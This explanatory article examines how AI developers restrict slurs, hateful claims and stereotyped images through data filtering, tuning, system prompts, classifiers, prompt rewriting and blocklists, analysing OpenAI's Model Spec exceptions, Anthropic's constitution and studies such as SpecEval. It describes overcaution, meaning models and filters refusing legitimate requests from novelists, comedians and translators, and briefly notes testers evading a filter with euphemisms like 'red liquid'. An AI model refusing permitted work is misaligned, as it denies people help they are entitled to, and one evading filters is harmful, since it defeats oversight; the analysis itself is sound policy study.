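# How developers restrict or allow words and stereotypes in generative model outputs

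## Where a generative system can restrict words and depictions

Generative AI systems write text and make pictures in response to a prompt, a request usually typed in ordinary language. The companies that offer these systems restrict slurs (words that disparage people for belonging to a group), demeaning statements about races or religions, and pictures that rely on a stereotype, a widely shared association between a group and a trait. Few of these restrictions can be absolute, because novelists, historians and content moderators have ordinary reasons to ask for the same material that a bully would request.

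A developer is a company that builds and trains a generative model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer is a business that builds its own product on a developer's model, such as a writing assistant for screenwriters. Company documents use other definitions and terms. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, "developer" means the customer who builds on the model. In Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, "users" includes both deployers and their customers.

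Some restrictions are tendencies the model acquired in training. The rest operate at the system level, through the instructions, input and output checks, rewriting and account rules that surround the model and shape what a user receives. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that the Model Spec "describes the model, not the entire product" and that monitoring and policy enforcement fall outside it.

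### How the systems produce words and pictures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next token in an enormous body of human writing. If writers have often put a slur or a stereotyped trait next to a group's name, the model learns to rate that continuation as likely, because the prediction task doesn't distinguish what people have often written from what is true or decent.

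Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. A common type, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided at each step by the prompt, until a picture remains. A prompt such as "a sheriff" specifies almost nothing about the sheriff's face, age or skin, so the model fills in whatever its training made likely, which may not match any real population. In its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a published account of the system's tested risks and the measures taken against them, OpenAI reported that the image generator by default produced people who disproportionately appeared white, female and young. It also reported that the model had learned to strongly associate traits such as blindness with particular objects.

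### A word, a claim, a depiction

Suppose a chatbot can also make pictures, and a screenwriter asks it to "write dialogue for a racist sheriff in 1955 and draw him". A developer could apply a rule to this request at several points, using different tools at each.

A sheriff in a screenplay may use a slur. Software can find the word by matching its letters, without understanding the scene, but a match is very little help in deciding whether to restrict the word, because the same slur can also appear in a court record or a threat.

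A character in a generated story may say that the Black families in his county are criminals by nature. This claim about a group contains no slurs, so to catch it, a check has to determine what the sentence asserts, about whom, and whether the text as a whole endorses the claim or attributes it to a villain.

The drawing can also stereotype people, even though it makes no statements. It might show the sheriff as the fat, sweating Southern lawman of many films, with Black townspeople cringing behind him. Stage directions can describe people in the same way. Some stereotypes are visible only across many pictures. One white male sheriff is unremarkable for 1955, but if a thousand requests for "a sheriff", with no date, all return a white man, the set of pictures is stereotyped. A check that judges each picture separately will miss this.

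Rules on hateful content mostly apply to protected groups, meaning people who share a trait that a policy protects. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc.", and Anthropic's policy also names caste and national origin. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters that run alongside the models Microsoft sells, includes personal appearance and body size in its hate category. OpenAI's examples of acceptable answers include jokes about a short, balding professor who asked for them, although such jokes concern appearance, which is on Microsoft's list. Similarly, OpenAI's rules could allow the sheriff's remarks about a fat deputy while Microsoft's filters flag them.

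### The path of the request

A developer can first restrict words and depictions when it chooses the training data. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI filtered out graphic sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols. The developer can inspect the data but doesn't yet know what users will request, so it cannot allow a word for a screenwriter and withhold it from a harasser. Filters also remove material they weren't meant to remove. OpenAI found that images of women made up a disproportionate share of what its filter for sexual imagery removed, which biased the model against generating images of women in general. It loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as hateful imagery.

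The next stage is tuning, further training in which the developer rewards the answers it wants and discourages the ones it does not. A tuned model can take account of the whole conversation, including the year 1955, the word "dialogue", and the four earlier scenes the screenwriter pasted in. However, OpenAI notes that the model rarely has information about the user's full situation, the later use of the output, or the safeguards elsewhere in the system. Tuning also makes the wanted answers more likely but does not guarantee them. Real use includes cases that training did not cover, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then fail on a new case.

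The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. A homework site for children might use it to forbid slurs even in historical fiction, and a screenwriting service might use it to ask for unsoftened period dialogue. OpenAI ranks such instructions in a "chain of command", with its own fixed rules first, then its system messages, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. A deployer cannot lift OpenAI's rule against hateful content about protected groups because that rule has the top rank. The default against ordinary swearing has the lowest rank, so a user can lift it by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. OpenAI replaced this version of the Spec in October 2026 and announced a reorganisation around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared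 the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

Whoever writes a system prompt knows the product and its audience but has to write it before the request arrives. Anthropic can partly address this by adding instructions to the system prompt during a conversation when an automated check detects likely misuse, as its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains.

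An input check examines the request before the model answers it. The check may be a blocklist, which stops any request containing a listed word or pattern, or a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text or image is to break a rule and triggers a block once the score reaches a set threshold. At this stage there is no dialogue to check. The sheriff request contains the word "racist" but no slur, so a crude check might stop it for the one word that makes the writer's purpose clear, while a lenient one might pass a request whose output turns out vile. Users can also describe what they want in innocent terms. Testers of early versions of DALL·E 3, for example, could ask for "red liquid" instead of blood. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two successive input checks, in which a language model compares the request with policy before it reaches the image generator, and a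 separate monitor then examines all the text and images that go in.

The drawing half of the request may pass through prompt rewriting, in which software alters the user's words before they reach the image model. With DALL·E 3, the chatbot added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures and specified attributes of the people to be shown. "Draw him" needs some such rewriting because an image model that received only those two words could not identify "him". The rewriting model works from the conversation, without access to the resulting picture, and OpenAI warned that its changes could alter the prompt's meaning. For example, it might drop "racist" or change the sheriff's race.

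While a model is writing, the developer can lower the probability of particular tokens, to zero if need be. This control is precise but takes little account of context. A slur may span several tokens that also occur in harmless words, so banning those tokens can block the harmless words too. A flat ban on the slur also removes it from a historian's quotation as well as from a sheriff's dialogue. Developers can intervene in image generation in a roughly similar way. When a classifier flagged a DALL·E 3 picture as sexually suggestive, the system ran the prompt again with a setting that steered the denoising steps away from whatever had triggered the flag.

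Only the output check can examine the finished dialogue or picture, so it can catch problems that the prompt gave no hint of. An early version of DALL·E 3, for example, occasionally drew public figures whom nobody had named. Depending on the design, the output check may or may not also receive the request. If a classifier receives only the sheriff's lines, its input is a page of racial abuse with nothing to mark it as part of a screenplay. In Microsoft's system, a deployer can have text sent to the user in segments as the model completes them, and the filter may then cut the sheriff off in the middle of a speech.

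Account rules work over a longer span. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company may respond to problematic content with a warning or a block, may prevent the user from sharing the chat, and in rare cases bans the account. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Such a review could pick up fifty "sheriff" scenes that all abuse the same named classmate, even if each scene would be acceptable alone. But it comes too late to stop the first scene, and it cannot track text that the user has copied elsewhere.

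At any of these points, the developer or deployer may over-block, which means stopping a request or output that the rule was not meant to stop. Anthropic tells its users that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", and Microsoft lists the blocking of legitimate content as a fault in its troubleshooting guide for its filters.

### Refuse, alter, add context, comply

Developers can have a model respond to a sensitive request by refusing, altering the text, adding context or complying. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives an example of each. The model should refuse to write fresh taunts to use on a gay schoolmate, but may offer to help with jokes that put nobody down. If asked for a roommate advertisement that says "no white people", it should write the advertisement without the exclusion and explain why. If asked for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites",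 it should supply a real one, label the source and explain the harm. It should simply comply with a request for a paragraph against "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, although the subject is sensitive.

The system could refuse to write the sheriff's scene, leaving the screenwriter with nothing. It could alter the line, perhaps by using a milder insult or replacing the slur with a dash. It could also provide the full line with a note on the period, or simply write the scene as requested. It is debatable which of these responses the 2025 rule on hateful content favours, because its exception refers to critical, analytical and educational contexts, and a screenplay fits that description less neatly than a history lesson does.

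The layer at which a developer enforces a rule limits how the system can respond. A classifier only produces a score, which the software around it uses to block the text or let it through, so it cannot write a milder line for the sheriff. Microsoft also offers an "annotate" setting for models, which attaches the finding and leaves the decision to the deployer. Prompt rewriting can only alter the request. Only the generative model can give all four responses, so the same rule against slurs may produce a refusal when the developer enforces it at the input check and a word censored with a dash when the developer trains it into the model. Alterations also differ in whether the user is told about them. The roommate advertisement comes with an explanation of what is missing, whereas a system can rewrite an image prompt without telling the user.

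### Why the user often cannot tell what stopped a request

Suppose the screenwriter gets the reply, "I can't help with that." The model may have produced it because of its tuning, or because a deployer's system prompt told it to avoid race. It may also be a stock message that the deployer's software displays whenever a filter blocks a prompt or an answer, in which case the model may never have received the request. In Microsoft's system, a blocked prompt returns an error code to the deployer's software, and a blocked answer returns a marker that reads "content_filter". The deployer decides what the user sees in either case.

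The instructions are also hidden. OpenAI notes that users may not know about system prompts, and that deployers may not know about messages OpenAI has inserted above theirs. Asking the chatbot for an explanation doesn't help much, because if the model has no information about the filters around it, its answer about what they did is only a guess.

Experimenting also gives ambiguous results. Text generation usually involves some chance, so a second attempt may succeed even though nothing has changed. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. OpenAI's invited testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the interface for deployers. The system-level measures sometimes differed between the two, so the same request could produce different results. A screenwriter who concludes that "the model won't write historical racism" may have run into a threshold that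 a deployer set. Outside researchers who test a finished product have the same problem. The refusal rate they measure depends on both the model and everything around it, and a deployer can change that rate without changing the model.

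## Contested uses: how developers anticipate them and write exceptions

A contested use is a request whose output is acceptable to some people or in some settings and objectionable in others, such as the screenwriter's request involving a racist sheriff. People don't disagree in this way about plain misuse, such as the request for new taunts to use on a gay schoolmate. That user had revealed both his target and his purpose, and nothing more a developer could learn about him would make the taunts acceptable.

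Some uses are contested because the system lacks a fact that would resolve the disagreement, such as where a text will appear. Others are contested even when all the facts are known, because people disagree about whether the output should exist.

A novelist writing a convincing bigot needs dialogue that would hurt people if someone said it sincerely. If the model softens that dialogue, the character becomes less frightening and his world seems kinder than it was. But the same dialogue would be just as effective in an abusive message to a real person.

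A history teacher who wants pupils to analyze a propaganda leaflet can use an authentic one from the 1930s, which adds little risk because it already exists. If the teacher instead asks a model for a new leaflet about a group currently in the news, to show that the old techniques still work, the model would have to write effective propaganda. Some teachers would value this exercise and others would keep it out of the classroom, and proof that the user is a teacher would not resolve that disagreement.

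A comedian who uses a wheelchair might ask a model to write jokes about using one for her act. Most people give performers more freedom to mock themselves than to mock others. Other wheelchair users may still dislike the jokes, and the model cannot check whether she uses a wheelchair.

A man receives a message in a language he cannot read and suspects it is abusive. A polite translation would mislead him about how hostile the sender is, which matters if he is deciding whether to call the police. A harasser could use the same translation tool to put his own insults into his victim's language, and the two requests may be worded identically.

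### Finding the cases before release

Developers invite outside testers, often called red teamers, to try to get unwanted output from a system before the public can use it. They also run limited trials and write their own test prompts.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 Preview* (2022), the system card for the company's earlier image generator, gives examples of contested edits to photographs, such as adding meat to a picture of a vegetarian, removing someone's religious clothing, or showing a married person holding hands with someone other than their spouse. Only people who know the subject would see such a picture as harassment, so a word filter would not block the request and an image classifier would not flag the result.

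For DALL·E 3, the following year, OpenAI planned the outside testing around categories of risk, including unsolicited sexual imagery and bias in how the model represented people. It cautioned that such testing explores what a system can do but is not a comprehensive assessment. It also gave an early version to a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted users on Discord, a chat service, and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. It found demographic skew in the pictures and about 3,500 images of public figures. In response to the images of public figures, OpenAI added new refusals, a longer blocklist of names and a classifier to remove such images after generation.

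A trial like this can reveal uses that no tester would think of, but only uses that its participants want. For example, a few early enthusiasts may not include anyone who illustrates textbooks on the Third Reich, so the trial could miss that use.

Testing can also uncover a contested use that the developer then treats as misuse. Some early DALL·E 3 pictures showed nudity in a medical context. OpenAI classed them as harmful and against its content policy, and used them to tighten the system's restrictions. A nursing tutor would probably not have considered them harmful. By October 2025, OpenAI listed medical contexts among those where its models may produce sensitive content.

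OpenAI took some of its test prompts for DALL·E 3 from the trial and used GPT-4, a language model, to write others where real examples were scarce. Some were innocent requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic in the park, that could lead the early model to draw suggestive pictures. On an adversarial set of such prompts, the rate of suggestive output fell to 0.7% in the released version. OpenAI also improved its classifier for sexual imagery. On one test set, the classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless pictures, down from 22.3%, and still caught about 88% of sexual ones. None of the evaluation areas OpenAI listed covered people with a good reason to ask for a sensitive picture.

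Later system cards count refusals of acceptable requests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported how the model handled requests that broke the rules and how often it refused benign ones on sensitive subjects. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) had a line for "unjustified refusals". These measures show when a model looks safe only because it refuses too much. They are weaker evidence on contested uses, because whoever builds the test has to label every prompt as violating or benign beforehand. Prompts that reasonable people would label differently are either left out or scored using the developer's label.

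Developers can publish the prompts they use to evaluate their models, which lets outsiders dispute individual cases as well as the overall result. OpenAI did this with an earlier version of its Model Spec, which it also put in the public domain.

### Complaints after release

Once a product is public, developers learn about contested uses from users whose requests it refuses. After OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and deployers told the company they wanted a "grown-up mode". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica and gore while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

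Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained a similar loosening in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a March 2025 essay published as the company released a new image generator. She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower rules aimed at real-world harm. For offensive content, staff had asked themselves whether their discomfort came from personal taste or a real risk of harm. The previous system had refused to make the person in a picture heavier, or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. Jang argued that such refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian.

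Her argument is convincing for a user who wants a cartoon character to look like a member of his own family, but weaker for a photograph of a real person. Making a classmate heavier can be a way of bullying her, and exaggerated eyes are common in anti-Asian caricature. The typed instruction can be the same in all these cases. A blanket refusal insults many people who meant no harm, but dropping it makes it easier for a few others to demean people.

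Jang also acknowledged the swastika's painful history but argued that a complete ban would remove it even from educational and cultural settings. OpenAI would instead work on better ways to recognise harmful uses. In 2023, it had relied on filtering hate symbols out of DALL·E 3's training data, a method that does not allow exceptions for particular users, such as museums.

Jang thought that people who set such rules find it easier to imagine a terrible misuse than to value the small everyday pleasures that a ban takes away. This seems right for staff working before a release. The bias may reverse afterwards, because users know at once when a chatbot has refused a request and can complain the same day. The target of a generated insult may never learn which system produced it, and often isn't a customer of the company.

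### OpenAI's ban on hateful content and its exception

OpenAI's Model Spec shows how a company turns such cases into written instructions for a model. The version discussed below is dated 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced it.

OpenAI prohibits its models from generating hateful content that targets protected groups, including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". As an exception, a model may refer to or depict such content in a critical, analytical or educational context if it does so "from an objective point of view" and does not endorse or legitimise the content. An accurate quotation in a history lesson would therefore still be prohibited if the model endorsed it in the surrounding text.

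OpenAI illustrates what it means by context under a neighbouring rule on violent extremism, using a request for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites". OpenAI's good and bad sample answers both reproduce the same short sentence about Jews. The good answer labels the sentence and explains its harm. The bad answer attributes it to historical materials of the 1930s and adds only that the slogan was common at the time.

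The example is easier than it looks, because the bad answer leaves out the explanation of the harm that the user had asked for and so would be wrong even if OpenAI had no rule about propaganda. The example does not settle the more difficult case of a historian who wants ten slogans for a table, with no commentary.

A disclaimer alone does not make an answer acceptable. OpenAI also rejects an answer that supplies a recruitment pamphlet for the armed group ISIS after a disclaimer of the group's views. Anyone could delete the disclaimer and use the pamphlet, but a recruiter could do little with a single sentence quoted in an analysis.

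OpenAI pairs the roommate advertisement that says "no white people" with an otherwise identical request that says "no parents". The model should write the second advertisement as asked, and a refusal would count as an error. Both advertisements exclude people, so the objection is to the trait used to exclude them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which groups are listed as protected. Parents are not on OpenAI's open-ended list, though a parent looking for a room might think they should be.

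The rules near the ban differ in who can lift them and in which contexts they name.

| Rule in the October 2025 Spec | Who can lift it | Contexts or conditions that permit the content |
|---|---|---|
| Erotica and extreme gore | OpenAI, through a system message | Scientific, historical, news, artistic or other appropriate contexts |
| Support for violent extremism | Nobody | Critical or factual discussion, as in news, historical analysis or education |
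| Hateful content about protected groups | Nobody | Critical, analytical or otherwise educational contexts |
| Gratuitous abuse of individuals | The user or deployer, by explicit instruction | Any context that breaks no other rule |

The word "artistic" appears only in the rule on erotica and gore. Read literally, the Spec therefore permits graphic violence in a novel more clearly than it permits a character's use of a slur. A novel about racism is arguably a critical context, and a model trained to follow the spirit of its rules might treat it as one. That argument is strong when the narrator condemns the bigot, but weak when the bigot narrates and the author deliberately leaves the judgement to the reader, because no sentence then takes an objective point of view. OpenAI could settle the question by adding "artistic" to the exception that covers slurs.

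Whether a model may write self-mocking jokes also depends on which rule applies. The balding professor is allowed his jokes because baldness falls under the rule on abuse, which a user can lift. For the comedian in the wheelchair, the relevant rule is the ban on hateful content, because disability is a protected trait, and her consent does not lift that ban. The model would have to classify each joke as demeaning to disabled people or not. The exception is unlikely to help with jokes that are demeaning, because a comedy act, like a novel, is not obviously educational.

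OpenAI might not want to rely on her word, judging by its reasoning about another rule. Its models may not tailor political persuasion to a particular person, even at that person's request, because anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the target. Someone could also pretend to be disabled to get jokes about disability. Yet the model accepts the professor's description of himself, presumably because a false claim to be bald does little harm.

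### Answering without knowing the purpose

OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour say that the model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to comply. When the intent is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should usually assume the best and help. The restriction makes sense, since a dishonest user can claim to be writing a novel as easily as an honest one. In its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, OpenAI also assumes "the very best" of its users and warns that those who break or circumvent its rules may lose access.

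OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle unclear intent. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which it published in August 2025 with GPT-5, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a celebration or building explosives. Older training taught models to either answer or refuse. The newer method focuses on the output and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. OpenAI found that this improved both safety and helpfulness, especially for such dual-use questions.

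The method suits technical questions because the answer can stop at a safe level of detail. A general explanation of ignition is still useful to the person planning the display. Offensive language has no obvious equivalent to a safe level of detail. The man who wants to know what a hostile message means gains little from a translation that leaves out the offensive parts, and a writer who needs a bigoted character can't use one who speaks only in mild insults. Judging the output may even make these cases harder, because a page of racist dialogue looks worse by itself than the request that led to it.

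### Does the transformation rule cover a translated slur?

The October 2025 Spec has a separate exception for text that the user supplies. OpenAI tells its models to carry out limited requests to translate, summarise, classify, reformat or correct such text, even when they would not be allowed to write it. The model may work only with text the user has pasted in, not text fetched from a link, and it may not add new disallowed content or fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the content gains little extra ability to do harm, and that many other tools can translate or check spelling. It also mentions content moderation as a legitimate use.

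By this reasoning, the man with the hostile message should get a faithful translation. The wording supports this less clearly, because the exception overrides only the rules on "restricted or sensitive content". Restricted content includes dangerous instructions, private information and copyrighted work. OpenAI gives erotica and gore as examples of sensitive content and does not mention slurs.

The order of the document supports the man's case. The ban on hateful content sits between the introduction to sensitive content and the transformation rule, along with the rules on erotica, extremism and abuse. If these rules form one group, the exception covers a slur. Moderators would also need this reading, since hateful posts are among the main things they translate and classify.

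On a stricter reading, the model should not translate the slur unless the critical or educational exception applies. OpenAI wrote that specific exception into the ban itself, with its own conditions, and the transformation rule leaves other policies in force, which may include the ban. If the two rules conflict, the model still should not translate the slur, because both have the top rank and OpenAI instructs its models to default to inaction in such conflicts.

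The broader reading is better because it fits both the order of the rules and the reason OpenAI gives for the exception. But the text is ambiguous enough that a model could still refuse, and OpenAI's examples of transformation do not settle the question. One translates a question about where to buy cannabis into German, and the other turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet.

Translation also makes it hard for the model to meet the condition that it add nothing new. A slur rarely has an exact counterpart in another language, so the translator has to choose a word with similar force that was not in the user's text. A literal translation may sound harmless or absurd. The model could give the literal meaning and explain in a sentence how offensive the original is. That would serve the man well, but a subtitler would still need a word with similar force.

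Correcting grammar can make a hateful message more effective, even if the model adds no new ideas. For example, a user might paste in a clumsy, hateful message to a neighbour and ask for better grammar. The argument that the user already has the content is weaker here, because he doesn't have the polished version. OpenAI leaves part of this problem to measures outside the model, such as blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity.

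### The version of 29 October 2026

The Spec that replaced these rules changes how a model should interpret a request. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how past conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and deployers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

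The guidance on context should help the novelist, because thirty remembered chapters about a segregated town are better evidence of her purpose than a single request. But a new user with the same purpose has no such history, and a patient harasser could build a false one. Mowshowitz summarised the advice as using context to adjust responses without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information.

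Context still cannot override the highest-ranked rules and can only help the model judge whether an exception applies. The default on social norms may be harder to apply to offensive language, since the people involved often disagree about the norm. A joke that is normal backstage at a comedy club may lead to discipline in an office.

Mowshowitz approved of much of the new text but criticised many of its new examples because several considerations already lead to the same answer, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. The older propaganda example has the same problem. A rulebook for contested uses needs examples in which the considerations conflict. Constantin noted that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, and that it admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

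### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic gives its Claude models fewer fixed rules. Mowshowitz contrasted OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. The version published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including help with biological weapons and sexual material involving children, but hateful language is not on the list. Claude is supposed to weigh the harm in a request for such language against its value, including its value as creative expression. Anthropic also lists refusing to engage with fiction and assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the faults of an overcautious model.

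Because Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose the response that would be best across that group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million means harm, because the requests are so dangerous, but it can help with others even if most senders have bad motives, because the possible harm is small.

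Considering everyone who might send a request works well for the hostile message. Most people who paste in abuse and ask what it means are likely to be its recipients, moderators or students, and the occasional harasser gains only what any translation program could give him, so Claude should translate it. The people making a bare request for fifty insults about gay teenagers would include many more bullies, and the harm to their targets is serious, so Claude should not write them. This method needs no special rule for translation and does not depend on whether slurs count as "sensitive content".

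The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows who the senders are, so Claude has to estimate the mix. A small change in that estimate can reverse the answer, so two versions of the model might treat the same novelist differently while both following the constitution. A user of OpenAI's models can at least point to a sentence in the company's rules and argue that the model broke it.

Anthropic sets firmer limits on its customers through its *Usage Policy*, which prohibits them from promoting hatred or discrimination. The policy applies to what people do with the product. A deployer who built a service for sending racist messages would violate it even if each message seemed tolerable by itself. A publisher whose novelists write racist villains would have a good argument that its use complies with the policy.

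### Measuring whether models follow the rules

A written exception helps users only if the model applies it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models follow their own developers' published documents. It used 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from an earlier constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot that Google's DeepMind described in 2022.

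For each statement, a language model invented situations where the rule would matter and turned them into prompts. A second step scored each prompt from 1 to 5 on how well it tested the rule, and the process repeated over several rounds. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores, and checked a small random sample by hand. They put the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers. Another model then judged whether each answer complied with the statement.

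For their main measure, Ahmed and colleagues had each developer's own model judge whether the developer's models followed its rules, on the principle that they should at least pass that test. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. The scores changed little when the researchers averaged verdicts from all three companies' judge models to check whether models favoured their own answers. On this evidence, OpenAI's models broke the company's published rules in roughly a quarter of the test cases.

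The researchers chose prompts that would put pressure on each rule, so the one-quarter figure does not measure how often the models break the rules in ordinary conversations. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Google's Gemini models had to follow rules that DeepMind wrote years earlier for a different chatbot. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

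The judges sometimes enforced a rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. OpenAI's Spec tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer that they lack expertise. When models explained how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which could save a life, the judges marked them down. An automated judge could make the same mistake with the hateful-content rule by failing a villain's speech because the exception does not mention fiction.

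The study's overall scores are even less informative about any single exception. With 20 prompts for a rule and a true success rate of 76%, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 20), or about 0.095. The margin of error is therefore roughly 19 percentage points, as large as the gap between Anthropic and Google. A single adherence score also combines opposite errors, since a model can fail the hateful-content rule by writing a taunt or by refusing a history teacher. A better test would use many matched pairs like OpenAI's two roommate advertisements, changing only the purpose or the trait, and would report the two kinds of error separately.

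For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues recruited 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, and ran three-hour workshops at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and online. The comedians wrote material with language models, completed a questionnaire about how well the tools supported their creativity, and discussed the results in focus groups.

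Participants complained that the safety measures suppressed material about minorities and their points of view, which they called censorship. They distinguished language that harms people from offensive language that serves satire or resistance, often by mocking the powerful. A rule triggered by the mention of a minority can easily fail to make this distinction. It is then most likely to obstruct comedians from that minority who write about their own lives, even though it is meant to protect them.

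A sample of twenty volunteers cannot show how often this happens, and comedians have more reason than most users to test a system's limits. The models date from 2023, before OpenAI adopted safe completions or published its Spec. Because the workshops used finished products, the researchers could not always tell what had blocked a joke. The study is good evidence that over-blocking can harm particular groups, but it is only weak evidence of how large that harm is today.

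Most of the comedians also found the models poor writing partners when they did comply. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The blandness may come from safety tuning, from language models' tendency to choose likely continuations, or from both; the workshops could not determine which. Whatever its cause, blandness is a serious problem for measuring whether exceptions work, because if a novelist asks for a villain and gets one with no menace, a test that counts only refusals would record a success.

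## Banned-word lists

A blocklist treats a word as a string of characters and checks only whether that string occurs in a text, whereas the exceptions that OpenAI and Anthropic write depend on who is asking and why. Developers have applied blocklists to requests, outputs and training data, and the consequences of a mistaken match differ greatly between these uses.

### Matching strings

The software first normalises the text, reducing different spellings of a word to one form. It usually converts capitals to small letters, and may also strip accents, undo common misspellings, or remove spaces and punctuation. These steps catch more disguised words but also create accidental matches. For example, removing the space from "this hit" produces a string that contains "shit".

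Next, the software compares the normalised text with every entry on the list. The simplest method looks for the entry anywhere, including inside longer words, so an entry for "ass" also matches "classic", "passenger" and "assistant". Whole-word matching avoids these errors by requiring a boundary on both sides of the entry, such as a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text.

Whole-word matching for "ass" misses "asses" and "jackass", so whoever maintains the list has to add each variant or write a regular expression, a pattern that describes a family of strings. The method also relies on spaces between words, which Chinese and Thai writing mostly lack. It doesn't resolve ambiguity either, since "ass" still matches in a sentence about a donkey. *Obscenity*, a free filtering library by the programmer jo3-l, offers word boundaries and a list of exempt phrases to reduce false matches,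 but jo3-l concedes that all profanity filters are far from perfect.

Once the software finds a match, it can block the whole text, mask the word, or stop the output at that point. Masking makes mistakes visible to the user, unlike a request that simply fails. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) describes chatrooms of the early 2000s, where "embarrassing" could appear as "embarr\*\*\*ing".

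Some programmers deliberately accept false matches. *New npm package for bot-makers* (Kazemi, 2013) introduces WordFilter, a free module for Twitter bots that post random or recombined text. Its list consists mainly of racist, sexist and ableist words that Kazemi would not say himself, and leaves out ordinary swearing, which he doesn't mind. WordFilter also matches entries inside longer words, because new compound slurs appear faster than Kazemi can list them. He was "willing to lose a few words like 'homogenous' and 'Pakistan'" to catch these slurs. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) points out that WordFilter also rejects "snigger" and "Scunthorpe", but accepts a sentence that joins the ordinary name of an ethnic group to a vulgar insult.

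Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, objected that blacklisting the name of an entire country, Pakistan, makes the country and its diaspora invisible. This objection is stronger for chatbots than for Kazemi's bots. A bot that posts scrambled headlines can discard one and make another because nobody is waiting for a particular headline, but a chatbot user who mentions a grandmother in Pakistan expects an answer. Veale similarly distinguishes a program that filters its own output, where overzealous filtering is acceptable, from a platform that filters what other people write.

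### How often a match is right

A banned-word list cannot separate hateful uses of a word from other uses. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 100,000 requests containing a listed word, of which 5,000 are hateful and the rest come from novelists, moderators, teachers and people asking what the word means. Blocking them all would wrongly block 95,000 requests. More accurate matching would not reduce these errors, because every request does contain the word.

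Such a block, which stops 95,000 legitimate requests and 5,000 hateful ones, does more good than harm only if answering a hateful request is more than 19 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. In general, if a fraction p of the matches is hateful, this ratio of harms has to exceed (1 − p)/p. For a slur that is hateful in 80% of requests, the threshold is only 0.25, so blocking is worthwhile even if a wrong refusal does almost four times as much harm as a wrong answer. The choice of entries therefore matters far more than the quality of the matching.

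The 5% figure also leaves out hateful requests that contain no listed word. If the service received 15,000 of those, the list would catch only 5,000 of 20,000 hateful requests, or a quarter.

A list works better if a match triggers a closer check instead of an immediate block. If the 100,000 matches came from ten million requests, a slower check, such as a classifier, would have to run on only 1% of them. The 15,000 hateful requests without a listed word would still bypass that check.

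### Suppressing tokens during generation

A developer can also block a word by setting the probability of its tokens to zero as the model generates text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes using this technique to block a list of profanity and slurs in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

The method is simple only for words that are a single token. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the token "cat" prevents "catatonic", but also every other word that begins with that token. The software could instead ban "atonic" only directly after "cat", but by then the model has already written "cat" and has to continue in some other way, which may produce nonsense.

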